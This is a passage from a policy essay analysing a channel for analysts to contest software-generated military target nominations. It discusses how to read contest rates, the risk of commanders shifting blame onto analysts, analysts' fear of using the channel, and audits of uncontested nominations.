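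A low share of justified contests does not by itself show that analysts are abusing the channel. In the fourth case, the software is much better, with only 2 of 100 nominations wrong. Four out of five contests are then mistaken, but the reviewer still spends only about two and a half hours for each justified one. That is little time for a chance to prevent an attack on the wrong building. A commander who judged the channel only by its success rate might close it when better software lowered that rate.

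Commanders could also use the channel to excuse a mistaken strike by saying that nobody had contested the target, much as the crew of the *Vincennes* treated silence as agreement. The rules should state that silence is not evidence that a target is valid and that the commander must still verify it. They should also forbid punishing analysts merely for not contesting a target. Otherwise the channel would shift blame to the people with the least authority, as Havinga and colleagues warned about stop-work policies. Commanders could still make the excuse, but the rules would give investigators a reason to reject it.

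The best-supported objection is that people may not use the channel. POGO found fear and resignation among federal employees, and Ford workers who had a cord to pull rarely pulled it. The last case in the table shows why this would be hard to detect. Fearful analysts file only 1.9 contests a day, 53 percent of them justified. The channel therefore looks almost as accurate as in the first case and takes much less work, but nine wrong nominations go through instead of four.

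Auditors could detect the difference by checking a random sample of the nominations that nobody contested. About 9 percent of those would be wrong in the fearful cell, compared with 4 to 5 percent in the first case. The higher error rate would show the commander that too few nominations were being contested, but the cause could be either fear or a lack of the information analysts needed to see the mistakes. Interviews by someone outside the chain of command could help distinguish these causes, and more imagery would help only if analysts lacked information.
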